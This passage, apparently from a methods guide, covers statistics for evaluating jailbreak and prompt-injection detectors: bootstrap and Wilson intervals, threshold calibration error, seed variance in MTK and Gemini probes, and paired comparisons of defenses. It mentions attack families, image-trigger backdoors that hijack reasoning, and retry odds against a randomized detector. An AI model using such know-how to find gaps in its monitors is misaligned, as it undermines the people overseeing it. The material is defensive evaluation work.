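Some datasets put every request into every template, so each prompt belongs to two groups. A bootstrap that redraws only the requests treats the templates as fixed. Fogliato and colleagues encountered the same structure in comparisons between two different people. A bootstrap that drew one person at a time, along with all of that person's comparisons, gave intervals that were too narrow at every error rate they tried. Procedures that reweighted both people in a comparison did better, but their intervals were too wide at some low error rates. For prompts, the equivalent is to redraw requests and templates separately, then weight each prompt by the number of times its request was drawn multiplied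 by the number of times its template was drawn.

Attack families are groups too if the claim is about attacks in general. MTK's mean TPR over the twelve families on Llama-2 was 57%. With the threshold frozen and the families fixed, treating prompts as independent gives an interval of about ±3 points. If the twelve families were a random sample of attack methods, their spread would imply about ±20 points. These families aren't a random sample, and three are versions of the same persuasion attack, so even ±20 is only a rough guide. Tehabsim and colleagues caution that their intervals don't measure how detection would generalize to new jailbreak strategies.

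The same rule applies to the calibration set. If each user sent several near-copies of a question, the recalibrating bootstrap should resample users instead of individual prompts.

### Small families and rates near 0 or 100%

The percentile bootstrap fails most visibly when a classifier catches every attack in a family. Every bootstrap sample then contains only caught attacks, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, whether the family has 19 prompts or 5,000. Likewise, if the classifier catches none, the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

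With independent prompts and a frozen threshold, two standard intervals for a proportion avoid this problem and need no simulation. If the classifier catches x of n attacks, p = x/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(np(1 − p) + z²/4)

The interval's center is close to the detection rate you would get by adding two caught and two missed attacks to the results, which pulls extreme rates toward 50%.

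The Clopper-Pearson interval consists of the true rates that are compatible with the result in both directions. Its lower end L and upper end U satisfy

P(Binomial(n, L) ≥ x) = 2.5% and P(Binomial(n, U) ≤ x) = 2.5%

with L = 0 if the classifier catches nothing and U = 1 if it catches everything. For a family of 19 prompts, the size of the smallest family in the MTK release, the intervals are:

| Attacks caught | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
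|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 19 | 100% to 100% | 83% to 100% | 82% to 100% |
| 18 of 19 | 84% to 100% | 75% to 99% | 74% to 99.9% |
| 14 of 19 | 53% to 89% | 51% to 88% | 49% to 91% |

The three methods give nearly the same interval at 14 of 19, MTK's result for this family on Llama-2, but their intervals differ more as the rate approaches 100%.

Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the true value. For 19 prompts and a true TPR of 95%, the binomial distribution gives the exact coverage of each method. The percentile bootstrap covers the true rate 61% of the time, mostly because the detector catches all 19 attacks in 38% of samples, and the interval then contains only 100%. Wilson covers it 93% of the time and Clopper-Pearson 99%. Clopper-Pearson's coverage never falls below the nominal 95%, but its intervals are wider than necessary. Wilson is the better default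 for describing a detector, while Clopper-Pearson suits an operator who needs guaranteed minimum coverage.

Fogliato and colleagues found a similar failure of the bootstrap in their simulations. At a true error rate of 0.1%, the error rates in the bootstrap resamples were often all zero, and coverage dropped far below the stated level. They recommend Wilson intervals with the adjusted sample size when error rates are low.

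Having too few benign inputs above the threshold causes another problem, but only for the recalibrating bootstrap. With 200 calibration inputs and a 5% target, the redrawn threshold almost always lands on one of about a dozen original scores, so the results are coarse but still usable. With a 1% target, the conformal threshold is the second-highest score. The redrawn threshold lands on the highest score in 26% of redraws, and no redraw can put it higher. A fresh calibration set of 200 would put its threshold above that original highest score about a quarter of the time. The bootstrap therefore leaves out the strictest thresholds, which have the lowest detection rates, so the lower end of its interval can be too high.

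### Small-sample intervals with threshold error

Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals don't account for error in the threshold. Zhou and Qin (2003), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity*, addressed this problem for medical tests. Sensitivity is the TPR and specificity is 1 − FPR, so they were estimating TPR at a fixed FPR. In their simulations, two new intervals were shorter and had more accurate coverage than the BCa bootstrap, a version of the percentile method that corrects for bias and skew. *A better confidence interval for the sensitivity at a fixed level* (2017) notes that one of the two, which became known as BTII, was the recommended method, and proposes two alternatives.

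*Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* writes out Zhou and Qin's approach for a related measure, the largest difference between TPR and FPR at any threshold. For TPR at 5% FPR, the same approach would be:

1. Redraw the benign and attack scores and reset the threshold.
2. Compute (attacks caught + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), which is close to adding two caught and two missed attacks.
3. Repeat many times and compute the mean and standard deviation of the results.
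4. Report the mean ± 1.96 standard deviations.

With 500 attacks, the adjustment moves the invented detector's estimate only from 80.0% to 79.8%, and the interval is still about ±9 points. The adjustment has a larger effect in a small family, but the interval can still shrink to a single value when the detector catches every attack. If a detector catches all 19 attacks and every redrawn threshold lies below all of their scores, step 2 gives 91.6% each time.

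Rufibach reports that Zhou and Qin themselves observed that BTII performs poorly when the TPR is 95% or higher and the samples are small. In his own simulations, with 20 or 100 scores per group, BTII's coverage was very poor in two of six settings at an FPR of 90%, where the TPR was high. The lowest FPR he tested was 10%, so his results don't establish how well BTII works at 5%, where 100 benign scores would leave only about five above the threshold.

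Rufibach's alternative fits a smooth, log-concave density to each group of scores before drawing the ROC curve. Normal distributions and many skewed, single-peaked distributions are log-concave. At FPRs up to 70%, his intervals covered the true TPR about as often as BTII intervals and were shorter on average. He advises against the method for distributions with two peaks. Scores from a jailbreak test set that mixes several attack families can easily have two or more peaks, so the method is safer within one family than across all of them.

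Fogliato and colleagues describe a simpler approach that combines two intervals. The researcher first finds a range of likely FPRs for the threshold, then calculates a Wilson interval for the TPR at each end of that range and reports the lowest and highest values. For the invented detector with 200 calibration inputs, the FPR range of 2.4% to 8.4% gives an interval of about 65% to 89%, compared with 71% to 89% from the variance formula. The combined interval is wider than necessary, but it doesn't shrink to a single point when a detector catches everything. Fogliato and colleagues found that a narrower FPR range often gives coverage close to the stated level, although the right width depends on the data.

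### The number of redraws

Two runs of the same bootstrap give slightly different endpoints because the redraws are random. More redraws reduce this difference. If the redrawn TPRs are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the standard error of either endpoint after B redraws is about

2.67σ / √B

For the invented detector with 500 attacks and 200 calibration inputs, σ is 4.5 points:

| Redraws | Standard error of each endpoint |
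|---|---|
| 200 | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.4 points |
| 2,000 | 0.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points |

With 2,000 redraws, the error is small compared with an interval of ±9 points. *pROC* uses 2,000 by default, which according to its documentation gives a good estimate of only the first significant digit, while 10,000 give a fair estimate of the second. There is little reason not to use 10,000 when each redraw only reuses stored scores, but fewer may be sensible when each redraw refits part of the detector.

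Drawing more bootstrap samples estimates the interval's endpoints more precisely, but it doesn't narrow the interval or make up for a small dataset. *Identifying Electrophysiological Prodromes of Post-traumatic Stress Disorder*, a pilot study of brain recordings, used 2,000 bootstrap samples to estimate how well its measurements could predict the disorder. The estimated sensitivities ranged from 58% to 68%, but all five intervals ran from 0% to 100%. Narrowing them would have required more patients.

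### Recent practice

*Confidently Wrong* (June 2026) freezes each prompt-injection detector's threshold at a target false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% and resamples only the attacks, 1,000 times for each combination of detector and dataset. This suits the paper's question, which is how a threshold chosen on one benchmark performs when the attacks change. But the intervals would be too narrow for the detection rate at exactly 1% FPR, because they omit the uncertainty from setting each threshold on 399 benign prompts, only about four of which score above it.

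The paper also reports each detector's confidence on the attacks it missed, but omits this figure and its interval when there are fewer than ten misses. It sets no such minimum for the miss rate, which ranges from 1% to 97%. The largest attack set has 396 prompts, so a 1% miss rate means only a few misses, and a Wilson interval would be safer there than bootstrap percentiles.

Tehabsim and colleagues used 2,000 redraws but don't specify which data they redrew. They remark that some detection rates are sensitive to variation in the threshold, which suggests that they included the calibration set, but a reader can't be sure whether their error bars reflect that variation.

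The most complete procedure comes from a different detection task. In *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (October 2026), Zhang, Wei and colleagues built a detector for hidden triggers in images that redirect a model's reasoning toward an attacker's answer. They set its threshold for a 5% FPR on 50 clean reasoning traces. To compute confidence intervals, they resampled the test items 2,000 times, keeping each item's clean and triggered traces together. They repeated the evaluation on each resample, including resetting the thresholds and refitting the simpler detectors used for comparison.

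Redrawing before splitting the data can put copies of one item in both the calibration and test sets. The copy in the test set is then no longer new data. Zhang and colleagues exclude such copies when they measure the FPR.

Their result for one attack shows how much recalibration can matter. The detector's TPR was 99.2%, with an interval from 69.7% to 100%. The attack succeeded on about 190 of 200 items, and with a frozen threshold, a Wilson interval for that many attacks would start at about 97%. The AUROC interval was only 98.4% to 100%, so the detector still ranked hijacked traces above clean ones in nearly every redraw. The threshold probably caused the low end of the TPR interval. A 5% target leaves only two or three of 50 clean traces above the threshold, so drawing one unusual trace several times can raise it sharply.

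Even this interval may be too narrow for an operator, because Zhang and colleagues report the mean TPR over repeated random splits into calibration and test items, which smooths out some of the differences between thresholds. An operator with 50 clean traces calibrates only once and has to use the resulting threshold.

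## How much does the result depend on the random seed?

Overall scores often change little between seeds, but the detection rate for a single attack family can change from 0 to 100%. The bootstrap intervals in the previous section don't include this variation, because the bootstrap resamples inputs and keeps the trained classifier fixed. To measure it, a researcher has to retrain the classifier with other seeds, reset the threshold each time and look at the spread of the results.

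### What a seed controls

The random choices that a seed can control affect different parts of an evaluation:

| Random choice | Example | What changes between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and order of training data | A fine-tuned DeBERTa detector | The detector |
| Reference examples | MTK's bank of 1,600 prompts | The detector |
| Random steps in the scoring algorithm | MTK's isolation forest, which separates data points with random cuts | The detector |
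| Attack prompts sampled for the test | The released MTK evaluation | The test |
| Split into training and test data | Any dataset without a fixed split | The detector and the test |
| Responses sampled from a language model | Gradient Cuff | The score of the same input |

When one global seed controls every source of randomness, a researcher can't tell from the spread over ten runs whether to train more stably or to collect more attacks. Giving each source its own seed and changing one seed at a time separates their effects. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) did this with a "data seed" for the split and a separate seed for the model. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that most deep learning evaluations varied only the initial weights, which contributed much less variance than the train-test split. Neither study shows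 how large these effects are in a current jailbreak classifier.

Some of this randomness ends when an operator installs the detector, because the weights and reference examples are then fixed. Gradient Cuff also uses sampled responses, which differ each time, so it can flag a prompt on one attempt and pass it on the next. If an attack has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 59% chance of getting through at least once in four tries.

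Other detectors do not depend on the seed. The word-based detector that Shire and Kim trained reached the same solution with all five of their seeds, so its standard deviation over seeds is zero. Its 46.2% false-positive rate on 872 public security-related prompts still has a sampling error of about ±3.3 percentage points.

### Resetting the threshold for every run

Retraining can move all of a classifier's scores without changing how well it ranks attacks above benign inputs. Suppose retraining the invented detector raises or lowers every score by 0.3. With the old threshold of 1.645, the results would be:

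| Change in all scores | FPR at the old threshold | TPR at the old threshold | TPR after resetting to 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 2.6% | 71% | 80% |
| 0 | 5.0% | 80% | 80% |
| +0.3 | 8.9% | 87% | 80% |

Each run needs its own threshold, set from its own scores on the calibration inputs. If the three runs shared one threshold, they would seem to differ by 16 points in detection, although they have the same ROC curve. Tehabsim and colleagues reset the threshold whenever they changed a detector's reference examples.

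Real thresholds can vary much more, and the DeBERTa detector's ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Shire and Kim report their main results at a threshold of 0.5 for every run, so the false-positive rate can differ between runs. At that threshold, their DistilBERT detector flagged an average of 25.4% of benign legal text, with a standard deviation of 19.8 percentage points across seeds.

Some training runs were better than others at telling the public security-related prompts from attacks, so shifts in the scores don't explain all of the variation between seeds. Shire and Kim searched for the lowest false-positive rate on these prompts with F1 at 0.95 or higher. Across seeds, this minimum ranged from 15% to 31% for DeBERTa and from 12% to 39% for DistilBERT. If retraining had only shifted the scores, the minimum would have been the same for every seed.

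F1 on ordinary test data varied by no more than about 0.002 from seed to seed, so a developer who checked only that score would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered.

### Fifty seeds of MTK

The results for MTK follow the same pattern. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated its released evaluation with seeds 0 to 49, plus each chat model's configured seed if it was outside that range. The AUROC averaged over attack families changed relatively little across seeds, but on Mistral, detection of the adversarial-suffix family ranged from 0 to 100% at the 5% false-positive target. The 100% that MTK achieved in earlier comparisons came from the configured seed, while the median over the 50 seeds was 30.3%.

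This one family also affects the overall average. MTK's mean TPR on Mistral was 60.8% over the twelve families. Replacing the 100% with the median of 30.3% would lower the mean to 55.0%.

One seed sets everything random in MTK's evaluation, so the 50 runs don't show what causes the variation. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore fixed the test prompts and the forest's random choices and redrew only the reference bank. Detection of the suffix attacks on Mistral again ranged from 0 to 100%, so the choice of reference examples alone can produce the whole range.

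The reference bank is not the main source of uncertainty everywhere. Variation between banks did not consistently exceed the uncertainty from sampling prompts, and Tehabsim and colleagues present their redraws only as evidence that MTK is sensitive to its references. The suffix family is also an extreme case. If its scores are as tightly bunched on Mistral as on Llama-2, even a small shift from changing the bank could move nearly all of them across the threshold.

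To test what the references do, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples in the bank. In one version the replacements were ordinary harmful prompts, and in another they resembled the suffix attacks without repeating any test prompt. They reset the threshold each time and averaged the results over three banks:

| Chat model | Suffix attacks caught, original bank | Ordinary replacements | Suffix-like replacements | Other eleven families, original bank | Other eleven, suffix-like replacements |
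|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

On three models, adding examples of suffix attacks greatly improved detection of those attacks but somewhat worsened detection of the other attack families. On Mistral, it worsened detection of both suffix attacks and the other families. A seed that happens to draw an unusual set of references could have similar effects.

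Tehabsim and colleagues traced one effect of the random draw to three formatting artifacts in the pool of malicious examples. A bank drawn from this pool may include some, all or none of them. On Llama-2, the AUROC for suffix attacks rose with the number of artifacts in the bank, with a rank correlation of 0.83 over 50 draws. Replacing the artifacts with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC, while replacing ordinary prompts had much less effect. The artifacts mainly changed the ranking and don't explain the low detection rate at 5% FPR.

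The seeds configured in the release performed unusually well. By mean AUROC, the configured seed ranked second of 50 for Llama-2 and first for each of the other three models. If someone had picked the four seeds without regard to results, the chance of ranks this high would be about one in three million (1/50 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 2/50). Tehabsim and colleagues don't infer why the seeds were chosen, and the ranks alone aren't enough to tell. A developer could get such ranks by picking seeds on separate validation data or by tuning other settings with these seeds already in place. In either case, the released results are not a reliable guide to how MTK typically performs.

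### One hundred seeds per probe

Choosing a good seed is legitimate if the choice uses validation data. For their Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. The loss is their weighted average of false-positive and miss rates, so the runs don't share a fixed FPR and the results can't be converted into a TPR at 5% FPR.

To measure how much selecting a run helped, they compared the chosen run's test loss with that of the run with the median validation loss. Across ten designs, selection lowered test loss by 0.008 on average, but two unstable designs accounted for most of the total reduction, and the median reduction was 0.003. For one linear probe, the chosen run was slightly worse than the median run.

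The choice of design mattered more than the choice of seed. Kramár and colleagues report a median test loss of 0.064 for the basic linear probe and 0.025 for the best design, a gap 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed. However, their detailed results give 0.025 as the lowest loss for a run chosen on validation data. The lowest median is 0.027, which makes the gap about 12 times the gain. They advise developers to spend effort on the design before searching through seeds, but still to train several seeds.

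The linear probe may be a weak baseline. In a separate test on public datasets, a linear probe trained with the same setup had a median AUROC of 0.814, while a logistic regression from earlier work, also a linear method, reached 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to training settings tuned for much larger probes. The best designs had a median of 0.975, which is 0.031 above the logistic regression, and picking the best seed on the test data gained 0.011 on average. On those datasets, the advantage of a better design over a well-trained linear method was about three times the effect of the seed, a much smaller ratio than 13.

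### The average run, the chosen run and the best run

A paper that trains many runs can report a typical run, the run chosen on validation data or the run that did best on the test set. The test losses of four Gemini probes show how far apart these can be:

| Probe | Median run | Chosen on validation data | Best on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over the prompt | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
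| Attention over the whole prompt | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Attention over short windows (10 heads) | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Attention over short windows (20 heads), scored by maximum values | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.022 |

The mean or median over runs supports a claim about the training method, because it shows roughly what result to expect from training the classifier once. It is the fairest way to judge whether a new design helps, since it doesn't depend on how many runs each research group did.

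If a developer trains several runs and keeps the one chosen on validation data, the result supports a claim about that whole procedure, including the number of runs. Choosing from 100 runs gives more room for improvement than choosing from five. The chosen run is the closest to what a company would deploy.

The best test result over several seeds measures neither. If the invented detector's TPR were normally distributed over seeds with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of five runs would average about 85% and the best of 100 about 90%. Some of that gain over the mean may be real, because some runs can be better than others, but the developer needed the test labels to identify the best run. Ranking the methods in the table by their best test results would put attention over the whole prompt ahead of the 10-head windowed probe, although attention over the whole prompt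 is worse in both of the other columns.

The best test result is still useful for judging the validation data. Averaged over the ten designs, picking the best run on the test set would have lowered the loss by 0.021. Selecting on validation data lowered it by 0.008, a little over a third as much. Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the test data different from the validation data, which makes a good run harder to recognize. They suggest a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen run closer to the best one.

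### The best-of-100 bootstrap

Kramár and colleagues wanted to know whether one design would beat another if someone repeated the whole procedure with 100 new seeds. Training another few thousand probes would be expensive, so they resampled the runs they had:

1. Draw 100 runs with replacement from the 100 trained runs of a design. Each run carries its validation loss and its test loss.
2. Pick the drawn run with the lowest validation loss and record its test loss.
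3. Repeat many times to get a distribution of test losses for that design.
4. Compare two designs by how often a loss from one distribution is lower than a loss from the other.

The 10-head windowed probe beat the basic linear probe in every comparison and the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of them. It beat the best probe found by automated search 51% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show which of those two is better.

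These frequencies depend mostly on a few of the 100 runs of each design. The run with the lowest validation loss appears in a redraw with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and is selected whenever it appears. The run with the next-lowest loss is selected 23% of the time, and the one after that 8.5%. For each design, one of these three runs is therefore selected in about 95% of redraws. A frequency of 100% means that the few top runs of one design all had lower test losses than those of the other, which is weaker evidence than 100 separate wins.

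Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem in the error bars of their main chart by fitting a smooth, continuous distribution to the pairs of validation and test losses, leaving out runs where training had failed. They then drew 100 artificial pairs from it, kept the test loss of the pair with the lowest validation loss, and repeated this 20,000 times. The resulting 95% interval estimates how much the reported loss would change if they trained 100 new probes and again chose the one with the lowest validation loss. The interval leaves out the error from having a limited test set, because the test inputs never change.

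That missing error isn't always small. In one test set of 431 prompts, each an attack that Gemini had rewritten as part of a story, the windowed probe missed 42.5%. Sampling error alone gives that miss rate an interval of about ±4.7 percentage points.

The same chart shows an interval for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash that measures something else. The model had no training seeds to vary, and Kramár and colleagues ran it once at temperature zero, a setting that removes deliberate randomness from its answers. They calculated the variance of its weighted error from the number of test inputs:

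variance = Σ (wᵢ / Σw)² × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ

where pᵢ is the error rate on dataset i, nᵢ the number of inputs and wᵢ the weight. This interval covers test-set error and nothing else. A reader who checks whether the two error bars overlap is comparing uncertainty about training with uncertainty about test data. Kramár and colleagues explain the difference in an appendix and say that choosing a seed was usually the larger source for their test sets.

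### Seeds and bootstrap intervals measure different errors

Suppose a researcher trains the invented detector with five seeds, resets the threshold each time and finds a mean TPR of 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard deviation describes how much individual runs differ. The standard error describes how precisely the researcher knows the mean:

standard error = standard deviation / √(number of seeds) = 4 / √5 = 1.8 points

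Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the runs are normally distributed, a measured value of 4 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.4 to 11.5. The 95% interval for the mean therefore uses a multiplier of 2.78 from the t distribution instead of 1.96, which gives about ±5 points. For an operator who trains one new run, the range is wider, about ±12 points, because a single run can be well above or below the mean.

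More seeds narrow the interval for the mean, but only the part that comes from training. If every run uses the same 1,000 calibration inputs and 500 test attacks, an unusually easy set of attacks raises all the results together. That error stays at about ±5.1 points, the figure from the previous section, however many runs the researcher trains. Treating the two errors as independent gives:

| Seeds | Error from training | Error from calibration and test data | Combined |
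|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±9.9 | ±5.1 | ±11.2 |
| 5 | ±5.0 | ±5.1 | ±7.1 |
| 10 | ±2.9 | ±5.1 | ±5.8 |
| 50 | ±1.1 | ±5.1 | ±5.2 |

Increasing the number of seeds from five to ten helps, but increasing it from ten to 50 adds little, and the time would be better spent collecting more test prompts. With only one seed, however, even a million test prompts would tell a researcher that run's detection rate almost exactly but not how the next run would turn out.

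Shire and Kim report the error from training, estimated with five seeds, and the error from sampling the test examples, estimated with a bootstrap of 10,000 redraws. Which error is larger depends on the measurement. At the shared threshold of 0.5, the DeBERTa detector flagged on average 31.4% of the public security-related prompts, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over seeds. The uncertainty in that mean is about ±6.5 points from training and ±3.1 from sampling the 872 prompts, so more seeds would reduce it most.

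A mean and standard deviation can be misleading if the runs form separate groups. For MTK's suffix detection on Mistral, which ranged from 0 to 100%, a plot with one dot per run would be more informative than any interval around the mean.

### Resampling both runs and inputs

A two-level bootstrap combines the two errors without assuming a formula for either. It needs the scores of K trained runs on the same calibration and test inputs:

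1. Draw K runs with replacement from the K trained runs.
2. Draw one set of calibration inputs and one set of test attacks with replacement, in groups if prompts share a request or a template.
3. For each drawn run, reset the threshold using its scores on the drawn calibration inputs, and compute its TPR on the drawn attacks.
4. Average the K detection rates.
5. Repeat several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

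All runs in a bootstrap redraw must use the same drawn inputs. If each run had its own draw, the errors from the test data would average out across runs, as if the researcher had collected a new dataset for every seed. With 50 runs, the ±5.1 points in the example would wrongly shrink to ±0.7.

This procedure gives an interval for the average run. If one run is selected using validation data, step 4 should keep only the drawn run with the best validation result. If the classifier is already deployed, the researcher should not redraw runs, because its weights are fixed.

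Resampling works poorly with few runs. With five, it can't include a seed better than the best run or worse than the worst, and the bootstrap variance is on average a fifth too small, as it is with five groups of prompts. In the example, the bootstrap would give a training error of about ±3 points instead of ±5. With so few seeds, it is better to calculate the training error with the t distribution and the data error from a bootstrap with the runs fixed, then combine them as in the table above, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

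### Repeated splits of one dataset

You can also get several results by splitting the data again. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends several random splits over one fixed test set. Hsu and Lieli (2021) point out in *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* that testing a fitted scoring model on independent data makes the standard methods for ROC curves valid again, but that the result may depend on the particular split. Averaging over splits reduces that dependence but doesn't add any new attacks.

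Suppose a researcher has 1,000 attacks and repeatedly picks 500 at random to test the invented detector, keeping the detector and threshold fixed. Any two test sets share about half their attacks. Over 100 splits, the measured TPR would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the researcher treats the results as independent and divides by √100, the 95% interval for the average is ±0.25 points. But that average is almost the same as the detection rate on the full 1,000 attacks, which has a sampling error of ±2.5 points, so the naive interval is ten times too narrow. If the researcher also retrains the detector on each split, the training sets overlap too.

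Random splits can also make the test too easy. If one paraphrase of an attack is in the training data and another is in the test data, the detector only has to recognize a prompt much like one it has already seen. Shire and Kim avoid this by keeping every paraphrase and disguised version of a source prompt in the same part of the data. A new split has to follow the same rule, and a claim about unseen attack families requires leaving whole families out of the training data.

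Qian and colleagues ran 330 configurations of their detector of new jailbreak methods over five seeds, each with one of eleven attack methods held out. Their windowed detector raised an alarm after 45.8% of the switches to the unseen method. If the 330 configurations were independent, the 95% interval would be at most about ±5.4 points. They resampled the held-out methods instead and got an interval from 33.5% to 62.7%. This interval is wider because the experiment contains only eleven methods, and running more seeds doesn't add any.

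Qian and colleagues repeated the evaluation on a second split with five new seeds. This checks whether the findings depended on a lucky division of the data, but the examples came from the same stored pool, and they caution that the new split is "not an independent dataset". The interval for the detection rate on the new split ran from 28.2% to 58.9%, about as wide as on the first, and narrowing it would require more attack methods.

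## How should two classifiers be compared, and what should the report state?

To compare two classifiers, a researcher should score the same inputs with both and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between their detection rates. Each classifier needs its own threshold, set to flag 5% of the same benign inputs. Comparing separate intervals for each classifier's detection rate is less reliable, because the intervals can overlap even when one classifier is clearly better.

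### A paired comparison on 500 attacks

Suppose detector A (the invented detector) catches 80% of 500 attacks, and detector B catches 76% of the same 500:

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| A misses | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 380 | 120 | 500 |

The detectors agree on 440 attacks, so the 4-point gap comes entirely from the other 60. If only A catches b attacks and only B catches c, the variance of the difference is

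Var(TPR_A − TPR_B) = [(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n

With n = 500, the standard error is 1.5 points and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 7 points. McNemar's exact test treats the 60 attacks as tosses of a fair coin, which would split 40 to 20 or more unevenly only 1.3% of the time. Both calculations hold the thresholds fixed.

If the researcher had tested A and B on two different sets of 500 attacks, the interval would run from about −1 to 9 points, which includes zero. Pairing narrows the interval because A and B tend to miss the same attacks, so an unusually hard test set lowers both rates. The correlation between their results is 0.66 in this example, and real defenses can be about as similar. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports φ, the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, for pairs of jailbreak defenses tested on the same harmful behaviors. For nine of these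 pairs, φ ranged from 0.47 to 0.72.

The separate intervals for A (76.5% to 83.5%) and B (72.3% to 79.7%) overlap, although the paired interval for the gap excludes zero. Separate intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths, which is 7.2 points here. The interval for the gap itself would exclude zero with a gap of 5.2 points on independent test sets, or a little over 3 points on a shared one. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two classifiers are equal. The unpaired interval here includes zero, but it is also compatible with a 9-point lead for A.

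Qian and colleagues avoid both mistakes. They added two alternative monitors to MTK, each of which escalates all further prompts once a stream of attacks seems to come from an unknown method. One monitor raised the share of successful attacks that the system intercepts by 7.4 points (interval 3.3 to 11.8), and the other raised it by 10.0 points (4.1 to 16.1). Qian and colleagues say the overlapping intervals don't establish a difference between the monitors, and that they calculated no interval for the 2.6-point gap. Both monitors ran on the same streams, so they could have calculated a paired interval simply by redrawing the same attack methods for both.

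*CivicBench* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated political video, reports paired confidence intervals. It compares detectors on the same resampled clips, and it resamples attacked clips in groups that share a generating prompt.

### Adding the threshold error

The interval of 1 to 7 points leaves out the error in the thresholds. With 200 calibration inputs, the variance formula for a single detector gives a threshold error of about ±8.2 points for A and ±9.1 for B, if B's scores also follow two normal curves. If the two errors are independent, as they would be with separate calibration sets, the half-width of the interval for the gap is

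√(3.0² + 8.2² + 9.1²) ≈ 12.6 points

The gap could then be anywhere from about −9 to 17 points, so the data no longer establish that A is better.

A shared calibration set helps if both detectors give high scores to the same benign prompts. A sample with unusually few of those prompts lowers both thresholds and raises both detection rates, so much of the error cancels. If B also flags a share ω of A's false positives, the correlation between the errors in the two FPRs is

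r = (0.05ω − 0.05²) / (0.05 × 0.95)

and the thresholds add this much to the variance of the gap:

(s_A² + s_B² − 2r × s_A × s_B) × 0.05 × 0.95 / m

Here m is the number of calibration inputs, and s_A = 2.7 and s_B = 3.0 are the slopes of the ROC curves at 5% FPR. The results depend heavily on the overlap:

| Share of A's false positives that B also flags | Interval for the gap with 200 calibration inputs | Calibration inputs needed to exclude zero |
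|---|---|---|
| 5% (chance overlap) | ±12.6 points | about 4,300 |
| 50% | ±9.4 points | about 2,300 |
| 80% | ±6.4 points | about 930 |
| 100% | ±3.2 points | fewer than 200 |

The last column assumes that the measured gap stays at 4 points. Even if the true gap is 4 points, the confidence interval from a new evaluation of the same size would include zero about half the time. Raising the chance of excluding zero to 80% would also take more attacks, because it requires a standard error of 1.43 points and 500 attacks alone contribute 1.54.

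A paired version of the recalibrating bootstrap accounts for the overlap without any formula:

1. Draw one set of calibration inputs with replacement.
2. Set each classifier's 5% threshold using its own scores on those inputs.
3. Draw one set of attacks with replacement, in groups if prompts share a request or a template.
4. Compute both detection rates on those attacks and subtract one from the other.
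5. Repeat several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

An operator choosing between two classifiers whose thresholds won't change can skip the first two steps.

### Equal targets and unequal false-positive rates

Two classifiers with the same target FPR can have different realized FPRs, and the one that flags more benign inputs has an advantage in detection rate. On Mistral, the thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set for a 5% FPR produced realized rates of 2.8% for the linear probe, 4.8% for MTK and 7.2% for HiddenDetect. These rates come from 500 benign prompts, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

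A difference in actual false-positive rates can explain much of the gap between two detectors' detection rates. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) compares detectors of machine-written text at thresholds set for a 0.1% FPR. Fast-DetectGPT caught 60.3% of machine-written documents and NormDetect caught 55.5%, but Fast-DetectGPT also flagged 21 of 7,521 human-written documents, compared with 8 for NormDetect. When Cui and colleagues moved NormDetect's threshold until it also flagged 21, the gap shrank to 0.8 points and its paired interval included zero. They chose the new threshold on the evaluation data, so this check helps explain the original gap but can't replace a comparison at calibrated thresholds.

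Qian and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared their two monitors with a simpler one based on the guardrail's own risk score. They set the simpler monitor's threshold to limit alarms to 5% of validation streams, but reused thresholds from earlier experiments for their own monitors. One of their monitors raised alarms on 10.3% of the streams that switched between known attack methods. They therefore say that the comparison does not hold the monitors to the same alarm limit.

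### Gradient Cuff on Llama-2

The 2024 paper that introduced Gradient Cuff set it beside two defenses that use additional trained models. LLaMA-Guard classifies prompts, and Safe-Decoding uses a fine-tuned copy of the chat model to steer its answers toward refusal. Hu and colleagues set Gradient Cuff's target to 5% and reported these results on Llama-2. The table also includes the binomial standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), for each rate p:

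| Defense | Reported FPR | Binomial error, 100 benign prompts | Reported TPR | Binomial error, 600 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | 2.2% ± 1.5 | 1.47 | 88.3% ± 1.3 | 1.31 |
| LLaMA-Guard | 4.0% ± 2.0 | 1.96 | 76.0% ± 1.7 | 1.74 |
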